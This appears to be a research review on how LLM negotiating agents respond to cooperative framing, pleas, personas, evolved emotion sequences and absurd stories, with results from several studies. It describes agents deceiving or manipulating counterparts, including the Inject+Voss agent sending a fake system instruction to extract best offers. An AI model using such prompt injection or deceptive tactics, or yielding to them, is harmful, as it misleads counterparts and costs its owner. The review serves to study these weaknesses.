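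The argument would not justify paying $108, even if the two sides really were alike. If the seller reasons as the firm's agent does, the seller should be as ready to come down to $92 as the agent is to go up to $108, but the seller asks only the agent to concede.

Checking what a similarity score was based on would help, but most of the models tested did not do so. In a further experiment with five models, the prompt said whether the score came from a relevant source, such as answers to decision theory problems, or from a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when a random score reached 100 percent. In the first experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen had cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

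Some models also overestimated how similar they were to other models. Kundu and colleagues showed models another model's answers and explanations on four sets of questions and asked how similar the two were. On very hard exam questions, the models rated each other as highly similar even though their answers seldom agreed. When the models played using similarity scores based on actual agreement on those questions, pairs achieved about 2 percent of the extra payoff that full cooperation would have brought, compared with about 62 percent when the scores came from their own ratings.

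This gives some support to the guess that cooperative agents expect to meet agents like themselves. But the experimenters' prompt supplied the similarity scores, and an agent might be more sceptical if a counterpart claimed to be similar. Kundu and colleagues warn that invented signals of similarity could be used to manipulate deployed agents.

### Whether prompt format explains these effects

Language models can respond to details of a prompt that don't affect its meaning, such as whether it uses bullet points, so an apparent effect of cooperative wording might be an effect of layout. Ye and colleagues tested how large layout effects can be.

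Researchers told agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma to be strategic and maximise their own payoff. They wrote this persona as prose, bullet points or a table, keeping the meaning the same. When GPT-5.2 agents played each other, those given bullet points cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2.

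GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the prose when its opponent always cooperated. Cooperating with this opponent earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the agent with the table must have defected in almost every round and the agent with the prose in almost none. The agent with the prose gave up two-fifths of what it could have earned, although it was instructed to maximise its payoff.

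Layout can clearly have a larger effect than most of the wording changes described above. How damaging this is depends on the experiment:

- Cobben and colleagues averaged over hundreds of scenarios, which removes the quirks of any one story. However, their comparison always added numbers, and numbers change the look of a prompt as well as its content. Their 10.6-point drop could be partly an effect of format.
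- Ye and colleagues tested a single moralised version of the game, so some other feature of that text could have produced the rise in cooperation.
- In the similarity experiment, only the percentage changed from one prompt to the next. Layout can't explain why six models went from never cooperating to always cooperating as the number rose.

Even the similarity results depended on the surrounding text. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating at the highest similarity levels in the first experiment, but when the prompt named a source for the similarity score, it cooperated more as similarity rose.

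Cooperative wording can have a real effect, but its size with one model and prompt is a poor guide to its size with others. This is a bigger problem for researchers measuring the effect than for a counterpart exploiting it, who only needs wording that works on the agent at hand. The agent's owner controls the format of its instructions, and in Ye and colleagues' experiment, the format alone could determine whether GPT-5.2 took advantage of an opponent that always cooperated.

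### How much cooperation comes from the model itself

Training can make a model cooperative. Companies usually train a base language model on large amounts of text, then tune it to follow instructions and behave helpfully. Teo compared base and tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 in the public goods game. The tuned models contributed significantly more in the first round. Tuning had the largest effect on first-round contributions, roughly ten times the effects of teammate and rival wording.

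Teo suggests that tuning gives a model a general tendency to cooperate. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts differed. A base model only continues text, so its prompt stopped just before the number of tokens, while the tuned models were asked to decide. Since a change of layout affected GPT-5.2, some of the difference may come from the prompts.

In another test, Teo told models what the other players would contribute and asked how much they would contribute themselves. The 32-billion-parameter model added 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token the others put in, similar to the 0.5 or so to 0.7 added by people who cooperate on condition that others do. The 1.5-billion-parameter model added only 0.12 to 0.23. A model that matches generosity is vulnerable to false claims of generosity. It should be less likely to respond to the seller of the monitor, who has offered nothing.

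Models from different companies differ even more. Cobben and colleagues gave 15 models the same Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, usually with each model playing a copy of itself. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the option that was best for both sides 98 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 59 percent, and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures are no guide to current products. But the gap is far larger than the average effect of stating the payoffs, so which model an owner uses may matter more than how a counterpart words its messages.

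The same study gives some support to the warning by Davidson and colleagues about testing a model only against itself. When different models played each other, the share of choices that were best for both sides was 6 percentage points lower on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss. A model that cooperates 98 percent of the time does well with a copy of itself but badly with a model that defects 98 percent of the time.

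An owner can't reliably judge an agent's disposition by its tone. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave agents a personality in their instructions and placed them in four kinds of conversation. One was a dispute in which the agent, as a buyer, wanted a refund and the seller wanted a bad review removed. In the dispute, agents told to be agreeable scored 10.3 on a standard count of positive emotional words, and those told to be disagreeable scored 4.6. In casual small talk, the two groups scored the same.

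The difference was less clear when a language model rated the speakers' personalities from whole conversations. Its ratings separated the personalities well in small talk and a joint planning task, but only weakly or partly in the refund dispute. The agents' vocabulary stayed just as warm or cold, but how they used it depended more on the situation. Pleasant words cost the owner nothing unless the agent also concedes money, so a better test is what the agent gives up and what it gets in return.

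### Accommodating the counterpart without getting anything back

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that an agent can misuse even accurate information about the other side. They had two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, negotiate the sale of a car. The agents had to settle ten terms, including the price, model, interior, warranty and delivery date. Each agent had its own randomly generated priorities. In some negotiations, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other's top priorities.

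Such a list should be valuable. A seller who knows that the buyer cares most about a luxury interior can offer it in exchange for a higher price. Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 negotiations for each condition and scored the results from 0, where an agent would do as well to walk away, to 1, its ideal deal:

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
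| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer benefited. Judging by the reported margins of error, the buyer's gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss is less certain. The information apparently did not help the seller, but it may not have done harm.

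The agents had understood the list. Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract from this reasoning what each agent believed about the other's priorities. By the middle of a negotiation, agents with the list were right more than 70 percent of the time, clearly more often than agents without it.

Sellers then tended to move their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted. Cosentino and colleagues checked whether an agent that made such a move also gained something on its own priorities in the same offer. On average, it gained nothing or even did worse on them. Where only one side had the list, that side usually got the least in return for its concessions.

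When the buyer and seller wanted different options for a feature of the car, such as the model or the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers could have charged more in return but did not. When the seller gave way on the model or the interior, the final price differed by less than $1,000 on average from cases in which the buyer gave way.

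This is closer to the seller's tactic than the games are, because it involves concessions in an actual negotiation. The agent learns from the seller's message what its counterpart wants. If it treats this as a request to satisfy rather than as information to bargain with, it will move towards $108 and ask for nothing in return, even if it doesn't believe that the problem is shared.

The monitor example differs in an important way because its AI agent is the buyer, and buyers in the car negotiations tended to hold back on the things they believed the seller wanted. Both roles used the same model, so a general cooperative disposition can't be the whole explanation. The model may have learned from its training text to please customers when selling, although the experiment did not test this. An agent that sells for its owner may be more exposed than one that buys, but buyers who alone had the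 list also got little back for the concessions they did make.

In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price also depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. If the firm's agent behaves the same way, an early demand for $108 could raise the final price whatever reason the seller gives for it. An experiment on the shared-problem claim would therefore have to compare the same demand with and without the claim.

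Cosentino and colleagues then tried to correct the agents' behaviour by forcing them to trade. Before each offer, an agent had to name something it would concede and something it wanted in return, then specify an exchange of the two. This did not lead to better agreements. One measure was how far a deal fell short of one that could not be improved for either side without hurting the other. For agents that knew each other's priorities, this shortfall barely changed, from 0.053 without the required trades to 0.058 with them.

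The share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13 to 20 percent for these agents, but that increase may mean little, because results from the same setup can evidently differ by about as much between runs. Both of the study's experiments included a condition in which neither agent had a list or a required trade, and the share without a deal in that condition was 13 percent in one experiment and 5 percent in the other.

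The required trades also applied to both agents, so the experiment did not test whether they would protect an agent whose counterpart did not have to follow the rule. They did not make the final agreements more efficient, but an owner facing a manipulative counterpart cares more about their own share. Sellers, the more accommodating side, scored slightly higher with the required trades (0.463 instead of 0.440), but the difference is well within the margin of error.

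Cosentino and colleagues conclude that agents can state a sensible trade but fail to carry it through several rounds. In one of their examples, the buyer proposed a reasonable exchange, the seller answered with a different reasonable one, and the two proposals interfered with each other. The firm's agent could similarly offer $108 in return for a longer warranty, receive a reply that mentions only the $108, and keep negotiating from that price without the warranty.

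## Feigned desperation and other personas in AI negotiation experiments

The seller who wants $8 more for the monitor could also beg for it, threaten to walk away, or be charming. Researchers have tested these approaches on AI agents much more often than the claim of a shared problem. They usually instruct one agent to adopt a persona, meaning a character or manner, and check whether it gets better terms than an agent without one. In the experiments below, researchers never told an agent to present its demand as a shared problem.

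### Begging and insults

An early test used NegotiationArena, a software platform on which two language-model agents exchange messages and offers. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, ran three games on it:

- **Resource exchange:** One agent started with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other with 5 of X and 25 of Y. Each tried to increase its total.
- **Ultimatum game:** The first agent had $100, and the two had to agree on how to split it or both get nothing. The classic version ends after one offer, but this one allowed several counteroffers.
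- **Price game:** A seller whose item had cost 40 ZUP, an invented currency, faced a buyer willing to pay at most 60. Neither knew the other's figure.

In the ultimatum game, Bianchi and colleagues told the desperate agent, "You must fake being desperate. Supplicate and beg to get more dollars." They told the agent with the other persona to be cunning and sly, and to humiliate and insult its opponent. Only the second agent in each game had a persona. Both agents ran on a late-2023 version of GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced, and each pairing played each game 80 times.

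Agents that faked desperation improved their payoffs by about 20 percent. Both personas had their most striking effect in the ultimatum game, where the second agent often got more than half of the $100 with either persona but never did without one. In one example without a persona, the agent described an offer of half the money as very generous in its private reasoning and accepted immediately.

The cunning persona won 82 percent of its ultimatum games, but its average payoff was about $49, much the same as without a persona. Some of its games ended without agreement, leaving both agents with nothing. Bianchi and colleagues excluded ties from the win rate, so the 82 percent omits these games. In one published example, the cunning agent rejected an even split with an insult and eventually got $65. If all its deals had been that good, an average of $49 would mean that about a quarter of its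 games ended without agreement. Rogers and colleagues found a similar pattern in people who paltered in online negotiations, whose better deals were offset by more frequent deadlocks.

These results don't isolate the effect of begging. An agent told to beg for more dollars may also ask for more dollars, and a bigger demand can work without any begging. In a separate set of price games, Bianchi and colleagues found that the final price correlated strongly with the seller's first price (0.72), and that agents tended to split the difference between the two latest offers. A desperate buyer who opens with a very low offer would therefore gain from the offer as well as the plea.

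### Seven personas in the same price game

In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) used the price game with the same limits of 40 and 60 ZUP. They ran 1,737 negotiations between six models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The buyer and the seller each had one of seven personas, including a control with no particular character. Each persona had three sets of instructions, so that the results would depend less on any one wording. One version of the desperate persona described the agent as "a calculated performer who exaggerates neediness to gain concessions".

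| Persona | Average price as seller | Average price as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 55.96 | 46.38 |
| Cunning | 55.08 | 47.04 |
| Selfish | 51.57 | 49.04 |
| Control | 47.54 | 50.99 |
| Desperate | 47.50 | 46.74 |
| Cooperative | 43.88 | 52.39 |
| Altruistic | 43.63 | 52.33 |

Desperate buyers paid 4.25 ZUP less than control buyers, about a fifth of the 20 ZUP surplus. They did about as well as competitive buyers, who applied pressure, and cunning buyers, who used misleading information.

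Desperate sellers gained nothing on price, possibly because of an error in their instructions. In the one negotiation that Jeon and colleagues print, the desperate agent is a seller, but its instructions are to beg "to lower the ZUP you have to spend", which makes sense only for a buyer. If other desperate sellers received the same wording, their results are weak evidence about whether begging works for sellers.

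The cooperative persona comes closest to the language of the shared-problem claim, since it aimed for win-win results. Cooperative sellers received 3.66 ZUP less than control sellers, and cooperative buyers paid 1.40 more than control buyers. Jeon and colleagues designed the persona to accommodate the other side readily, so these results show what can happen to an agent with a cooperative disposition, rather than one that uses cooperative language as a tactic. Competitive and cunning sellers did especially well when the buyer was cooperative or altruistic.

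The study can't show how often a persona kept an agent from reaching a deal. Jeon and colleagues counted a negotiation as a draw if the agents either failed to agree within ten turns or agreed on a price of exactly 50. The paper lists all 96 draws at a price of 50, so the averages in the table may treat failed negotiations as deals at that price. It also gives no margins of error for these averages.

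### Recognising a plea and paying anyway

The negotiation that Jeon and colleagues print shows how begging can work on an agent that recognises it as a tactic. The desperate seller opened at 80 ZUP and complained about the item's production cost. The buyer, which had a competitive persona, noted in its private reasoning that the emotional appeal seemed to be a tactic and planned to ignore such appeals. It then offered 40.

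The buyer eventually raised its offer to 48. In its private reasoning, the seller noted that this gave it a profit of 8 and planned to make a final attempt at 50 while appearing to be at breaking point. It then begged for "just 2 more ZUP" and claimed that a lower price would make it default on its loans. The buyer accepted, reasoning that the seller's emotional state suggested 50 was its lowest price and that the seller might walk away if pushed further.

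The buyer treated the tears as evidence about the seller's reservation price, which was really 40, and its reasoning expressed no pity. Even an agent with λ = 0, which values only its owner's dollars, could make the same mistake. Emotional appeals are hard to ignore when they also seem to contain information. The buyer still had a profitable deal, and the error cost it at most 2 ZUP if the seller would otherwise have taken 48.

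### Searching for a profitable sequence of emotions

A persona normally keeps the same manner throughout a negotiation. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead looked for profitable sequences of emotions using an evolutionary search, which repeatedly keeps, combines and varies the most successful candidates.

Before each message, their buyer agent received a short line telling it what it felt. The options were anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. A table of probabilities determined which emotion came next. After sadness, for example, the table might give sadness again a 60 percent chance and anger a 20 percent chance. This table, together with a setting for how random the model's wording should be, made up what the researchers call a policy. The search worked as follows:

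1. Create 20 policies, each with random sequences of emotions.
2. Let each policy guide a buyer through a negotiation of up to 30 turns.
3. Score the result. A negotiation without a deal scores 0. A deal scores the buyer's savings divided by 1 + log(number of turns). Savings range from 0, if the buyer pays the asking price, to 1, if the buyer pays only what the item cost the seller.
4. Keep the best quarter of the policies. Choose parents for new policies at random, giving those with higher scores a better chance.
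5. Combine the parents by cutting their emotion sequences at a random point and joining the pieces. Then replace some of the emotions with random ones.
6. Count how often each emotion follows each other emotion in the new sequences, and move the probabilities in the table towards those counts.
7. Repeat from the second step for five generations, and use the policy with the best score.

Suppose a seller asks $200 for an item that cost $100, and the buyer gets it for $150. The savings are 0.5. With natural logarithms, the deal scores 0.19 if it took five turns and 0.15 if it took ten. To score 0.19 in ten turns, the buyer would have to bring the price down to about $137. The search therefore favours emotions that lead to low prices in few turns, and the score does not depend on whether the buyer is honest.

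Long and colleagues tested the method on 20 cases from CraigslistBargain, a collection of negotiations over goods and housing, with prices from $50 to $5,000. Buyers and sellers ran on GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3.1, in all nine combinations. In every combination, buyers with an evolved policy saved more than buyers with one fixed emotion or none. They also reached agreement nearly every time, and in fewer turns. Average savings were 11.4 percent after one generation of the search and 41.7 percent after five. Five more generations brought no gain.

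Fixed emotions had more varied effects. Buyers who stayed angry or disgusted often saved more than buyers without an emotion, but negative emotions led to more failed negotiations than positive ones. Sellers running on GPT-5-mini conceded to angry or disgusted buyers but resisted sad or fearful ones. DeepSeek sellers were more responsive to sadness and fear, although Long and colleagues also report that emotions helped only GPT-5-mini buyers against them. Gemini sellers hardly responded to any fixed emotion, but the evolved policies still worked on them.

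The comparison gives the evolved policies an advantage, however. Each one was the best of about a hundred attempts, and Long and colleagues tested it against the same opponents it had practised on. The buyers without an emotion had no such practice. A search over something unrelated to emotion, such as the size of the first offer, might also have found savings, but they did not run one. The method would still be useful to a counterpart who knows which model an agent runs on and can rehearse against it.

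The sellers' instructions also made them easier to persuade. They could never raise their price, and Long and colleagues told them to strongly consider accepting or meeting halfway once the gap was within $10. The sellers were supposed to have no emotion, but their instructions include a slot for an emotion, and in the printed dialogues they sigh and talk about how hard it is to part with their goods. In one dialogue, a seller refuses $600 for a bicycle, then offers it for $500 in the same message.

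Long and colleagues also report that sellers developed manipulative tactics through the search, such as warning that the price would rise if the buyer didn't commit within five rounds. But the search changed only the buyers' emotions, so the sellers' tactics more likely came from the models' training text or from their instructions to get the highest possible price.

Three of the printed dialogues include something close to the shared-problem claim. The buyers mostly plead poverty, saying for example that they will have to skip meals, but near the end they switch to talk of a joint sacrifice:

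| Item | Asking price | Seller's price before the joint appeal | Buyer's proposal | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandelier | $120 | $100 | $96 | $100 |
| Used car | $3,000 | $2,500 | $2,450 | $2,500 |
| Studio flat | $1,900 | $1,800 | $1,775 | $1,800 |

In the negotiation over the flat, the buyer argued that at $1,775 "we both make a small sacrifice". The sellers had all lowered their prices earlier, while the buyers were pleading, but none did so again after the appeal to a joint sacrifice. This is weak evidence that such appeals fail. Long and colleagues selected the dialogues as illustrations, the appeals came late, and the sellers had already called their prices the lowest they could accept or said they were meeting in the middle. The earlier concessions may also have come from ordinary haggling.

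### Debtors who plead, threaten or stall

Four of the five researchers behind EvoEmo also studied negotiations over late debts. In *EQ-Negotiator*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a creditor agent and a debtor agent agree on when the debtor would repay a business loan of roughly $20,000 to $50,000. The debtor wanted more time. The researchers measured how much it got by dividing the agreed number of days by the number the creditor first proposed. If the creditor asked for repayment in 10 days and settled for 36, the result was 3.6.

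All the debtors ran on GPT-4o-mini. In one set of tests, Long and colleagues gave them a fixed negative emotion. The creditors in this table had no special defence:

| Debtor's emotion | GPT-4o-mini creditor: agreements | GPT-4o-mini creditor: time multiple | DeepSeek-7B creditor: agreements | DeepSeek-7B creditor: time multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 3.6 | 75% | 5.5 |
| Sadness | 80% | 4.1 | 50% | 2.0 |
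| Fear | 100% | 2.4 | 70% | 3.7 |
| Anger | 100% | 5.5 | 75% | 3.1 |
| Disgust | 85% | 3.5 | 40% | 8.2 |

Sadness did not reliably gain debtors more time. Against the smaller DeepSeek model, sad debtors got less time than debtors without an emotion, and half of their negotiations failed. Against GPT-4o-mini, they got slightly more time but fewer agreements. Most of the differences in time could easily be due to chance. For example, the margin of error for angry debtors facing GPT-4o-mini runs from 2.5 to 8.4. The number of negotiations behind each figure is also unclear. Long and colleagues mention 50 scenarios, but one negotiation per scenario can't produce an agreement rate of 85 or 95 percent.

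A harder set of tests gave debtors explicit tactics:

- **Playing the victim:** The debtor emphasised its suffering and helplessness to gain sympathy.
- **Threatening:** It hinted at default or legal action.
- **Stonewalling:** It refused to negotiate, avoided questions and delayed its replies.
- **Cheating:** It made false promises and gave misleading information about its ability to pay.

Long and colleagues compared ordinary creditors with creditors that used their system, EQ-Negotiator. The system classifies the emotion in each of the debtor's messages and uses a table of payoffs to choose an emotion for the creditor's reply. If at least four of the debtor's last five messages were negative, it switches to a statistical model that estimates how the exchange is developing. The creditor might then become firmer towards a debtor who seems manipulative, or calmer towards one in distress.

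Without the system, the larger creditor models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, were better than the small ones at countering cheating, victim-playing and threats. Against stonewalling, small models with the system got faster repayment than the larger models without it. Long and colleagues say the same about threats, so the larger models apparently handled threats better than small models without the system, but not as well as small models with it.

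This gives some reason to think that a capable model can resist a plea for sympathy. But that resistance is only relative, because Long and colleagues instructed every creditor to make concessions. Creditors had to move closer to the debtor's last proposal with each reply, and to consider accepting once the two sides were five to ten days apart. A creditor free to refuse might have conceded less to every kind of debtor.

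Debt also differs from the sale of a monitor because hardship can be a good reason to concede. If a debtor has no cash, a creditor may recover more by waiting than by insisting on immediate payment. An agent that dismissed every claim of hardship would lose some of the money that waiting could recover.

### Warmth and dominance in a competition

The shared-problem claim is closer in tone to friendliness than to begging. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied friendliness in a competition led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent then faced every other, in about 120,000 negotiations overall. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, and over a lease and a job offer that each had several terms. They all ran on GPT-4o-mini,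 so differences in their results came mainly from the instructions.

The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasised warmth and, separately, dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive, competitive and focused on one's own interests.

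Warmer agents reached more agreements, both in negotiations over price alone and in those with several issues. When they reached a deal, though, they claimed less of the value. In negotiations with several issues, the extra agreements more than made up for this, so warmer agents earned more points on average. Dominance had no significant effect on how often agents reached a deal. When they reached one, more dominant agents earned more points, but the two sides created less value together.

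So warmth is most useful when a negotiation might otherwise fail. If the firm and the monitor's seller would almost certainly agree anyway, the firm has less to gain from a warm agent and could still end up with a smaller share.

These are correlations between instructions and results. People who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues did not take the same instructions and change only the warmth, so they can't show that warmth itself caused the agreements.

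MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) announced a later version of the study, published in *PNAS* and covering more than 180,000 negotiations. It presents warm agents as consistently more successful than ruthless ones. It omits that warm agents claimed a smaller share per deal in the 2025 version, which matters to an owner who wants to know how much a warm agent will concede.

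The announcement also describes individual agents, and some of the warmth was clearly tactical. An agent called Therapist 2.0 was told to think of itself as a therapist, to put building rapport above everything else, and to use what it learned from listening "to get every drop of value you can out of this deal". It was good at reaching deals and claiming value, and it left counterparts with a favourable impression. An agent called The Art of the Deal was told to win by ruthless tactics without regard for fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value.

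Therapist 2.0 is the closest parallel to false shared-problem framing in these studies, because it combined concern for the other side with the aim of taking as much as possible. However, it was one agent among hundreds, and MIT Sloan does not say whether its friendly talk, its questions or its offers explain its results. The wider competition results don't distinguish sincere from tactical warmth either, because the warmth score measures only how much the instructions emphasise warmth.

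Vaccaro and colleagues also counted words in the transcripts and found that agents with warmer instructions thanked their counterparts more and used words such as "we" and "our" more often. These agents claimed less per deal, so saying "we" was not associated with a larger share on average. But many of them may have conceded because their aim was sincerely cooperative, like that of the cooperative persona in Jeon and colleagues' study. We can't tell from the word counts what happens when an agent says "we" and concedes nothing.

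The agent that claimed the most value, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection instead. It sent counterparts what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one, and assured them that it would not see the answers. It then used those answers against them. Counterparts' ratings of the experience put Inject+Voss in the bottom 4 percent. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by working through its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it would walk away. It reached agreement 81 percent of the time and still ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, which suggests that an agent can get a good share without pleading or being ruthless.

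### How a plea differs from the claim of a common problem

Begging and false shared-problem framing both appeal to concern for the other side. An agent that wants to spare the seller a loss may pay more for the monitor if the seller says it can't afford to sell for less, or that the talks are costing it money. Either claim has more effect on an agent with a higher λ, and a moving plea might also raise λ by making the agent care more about the seller.

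But a seller who begs for $8 is openly asking for a favour, and the agent can see that its owner would pay for it. If the seller instead says "we both lose if this drags on", the claim is that paying would benefit the owner too. An agent with λ = 0 could therefore ignore every plea for pity and still accept $108, because it overestimated what further talks would cost its owner.

A threat and a shared-problem claim both warn the owner of a loss. A debtor who hints at default makes it clear that the debtor would cause the loss, while the seller of the monitor doesn't mention its own part in the delay. Because of this difference, an agent can weigh a threat by asking whether the other side would really carry it out, but may never ask that about a problem presented as shared.

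The two kinds of appeal also look different in a transcript. The competitive buyer in Jeon and colleagues' example recognised begging at once, because tears and loans have little to do with an item's market price. But a remark that delay is bad for everyone is ordinary business language, and it may well be true. A filter for distress or hostility would miss it, and an agent trained to resist begging might still accept a calm appeal to the common interest.

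For the same reasons, the 20 percent gain in NegotiationArena and the 4.25 ZUP in the seven-persona study can't be used to estimate what the shared-problem claim would earn. Both figures also come from old models, so they don't show whether such appeals still work on recent ones. If they do, an owner would have reason to worry about how a cooperative agent responds to the shared-problem claim too. The owner has to test that claim separately even if appeals to pity no longer work, since it doesn't depend on pity.

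## Whether the outcome depends on the sender's appeal or on the receiving agent

Most of the persona experiments had only a few models on the receiving side, so they can't show how much the result depends on the receiver. This matters because the firm should concentrate on the messages that reach its agent if the seller's wording determines whether the firm pays $108, and on choosing and training the agent if the outcome depends on the agent instead.

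Several relevant studies from 2025 and 2026 tested requests for money, absurd stories, advertising tricks and general persuasion, but not the shared-problem claim.

### One agent asks and the other holds $100

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how much each side contributes to the result. In its tournament of 1,049 games, fifteen agents all played each other in both roles. The requester tried to raise money for a cause, and the holder had won $100 in an imaginary lottery. The holder's instructions allowed it to donate or invest if that seemed reasonable, but told it to prioritise keeping as much as possible. The requester could use emotion, urgency or logic, but not threats or deception. Each side had up to ten turns.

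Because every requester met every holder, Sadab and colleagues could estimate how much of the variance in the transfers (a measure of how widely they spread) came from each side. They also repeated the calculation without the agents most likely to exaggerate the gap:

| Agents included | Share due to the holder | Share due to the requester |
|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 47% | 2% |
| Without three holders that gave away almost nothing | 41% | 3% |
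| Without two agents that the researchers had trained to persuade | 29% | 2% |
| Without either group | 22% | 4% |

Most of the remaining variance was between games played by the same two agents. The holder mattered more than the requester in every version, but the size of the gap clearly depends on which agents take part. In the last row, the holder's share could be anywhere from 1.4 to 8.9 times the requester's, given the margin of error.

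The 2 percent is a small share of the variance, but it can still mean a lot of money. DeepSeek-R1 raised $31.90 a game on average, and Mistral Nemo raised $14.60. Transfers ranged from nothing to $100, so even differences like this explain little of the total spread. If requesters used a certain appeal in half of their games, and it added $6 to an average transfer of about $21, that appeal would account for less than 1 percent of the variance by the usual formula.

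Sadab and colleagues also varied the appeal itself. In half of the games, the requester spoke for one identifiable person in need, and in the other half for a group of people in a humanitarian crisis. Some research on charity has found that people give more to a single identified person, though other researchers dispute this. The change affected what requesters wrote, since they named a particular person in 80 percent of messages for an individual and 44 percent of messages for a group. Transfers averaged $19.80 for the individual and $22.02 for the group, a difference that chance could explain. A statistical test ruled out a difference of more than about $6.50 in either direction.

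That result covers one change to one kind of plea, and Sadab and colleagues warn against concluding that wording never matters. When they held both agents' identities constant, messages that named a dollar amount or stressed urgency were associated with larger transfers. The transfers may partly explain the messages, because games last longer when the holder concedes, which leaves more room for such requests. By their own descriptions, requesters relied mostly on thanks, rapport and emotion, and chose an explicit logical argument in fewer than 1 percent of their turns.

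### Refusing the opening request

Holders seldom conceded gradually. They gave nothing in 47 percent of the games and everything in 11 percent. Holders whose first concession was $5 or less gave away the full $100 in only 4 percent of games, compared with 80 percent when the first concession was between $25 and $50.

Holders that refused the opening request more often tended to lose less overall (rank correlation −0.73). One exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused only 27 percent of opening requests but made small first concessions and gave away 11 percent of its money. Twenty opening turns per agent were enough to rank the agents almost as well as the full tournament did.

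Recognising persuasion did not reliably prevent concessions. A holder was less likely to concede on a turn when its private reasoning named the attempt to persuade it. But Claude Opus 4.6 named such attempts in 22 percent of turns and gave away 30 percent of its money, while Grok 4 named them in 24 percent and gave away 0.3 percent. The buyer in Jeon and colleagues' price game had also recognised a plea as a tactic and paid anyway.

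Sadab and colleagues then changed the holder by fine-tuning it. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, further on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant was always the persuader and almost never had to decline anything. As a holder, the original model gave away 12 percent of its money, and the fine-tuned one gave away 84 percent. The average concession on the first turn rose from $4.71 to $29.78.

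A company that trains a sales agent on persuasive conversations could therefore make the agent worse at protecting the company's money. Standard safety tests might not reveal the change, because they check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and asking for a donation isn't harmful. However, the experiment doesn't prove that the lack of refusals caused the change, because Sadab and colleagues did not train a comparison model on similar dialogues that included refusals. They also ran the fine-tuned model as a compressed local copy and the original through an online service.

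Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a better one, produced the opposite change. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 trained on 842 turns by Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, taken from games in which they gave nothing. It gave away 95 percent of its money before this training and 1 percent afterwards.

The same student also learned to ask for money by imitating successful requesters. This raised its average take from 44 to 68 percent against two small models that had not taken part in the training, but the trained requester got only 2 percent from the holder trained to refuse.

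All these results come from a game in which the holder gets nothing in return for its money, so refusing is always right given its instructions. But if the firm's agent refused every offer for the monitor, the firm would lose the $20 it would gain at a price of $100. The distilled holder learned only from games that ended with no transfer, and nobody tested whether it would still accept a good trade.

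A requester in this game also can't make a convincing claim about a shared problem, because the holder has no deal to lose and delay doesn't hurt it. Sadab and colleagues add that part of the holder's share may reflect how strictly each model follows the instruction to keep the money. They did not test a neutral instruction.

### Absurd stories in a bean market

In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (2026), Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft used a game closer to the monitor sale, because both sides could gain from a deal. The seller had ten coffee beans and valued each at $4. The buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8. They had five turns to agree.

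To find tactics that people wouldn't normally think of, the researchers had a language model read 2,500 Wikipedia articles and turn each one into about a dozen bargaining tactics, roughly 30,000 in total. Using a tactic drawn from an article on neural networks, one buyer claimed that its wallet's algorithm was mathematically unable to pay more than $3 a bean. Other buyers invented an international treaty that capped the price at $2.

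Such stories sometimes persuaded sellers to accept less than $4 a bean, which is worse than keeping the beans:

| Seller's model | Games in which the seller made a loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

According to a note in the article, the version of GPT-5 used was GPT-5.1. When it played against itself without any special tactics, neither side made a loss in 1,000 games.

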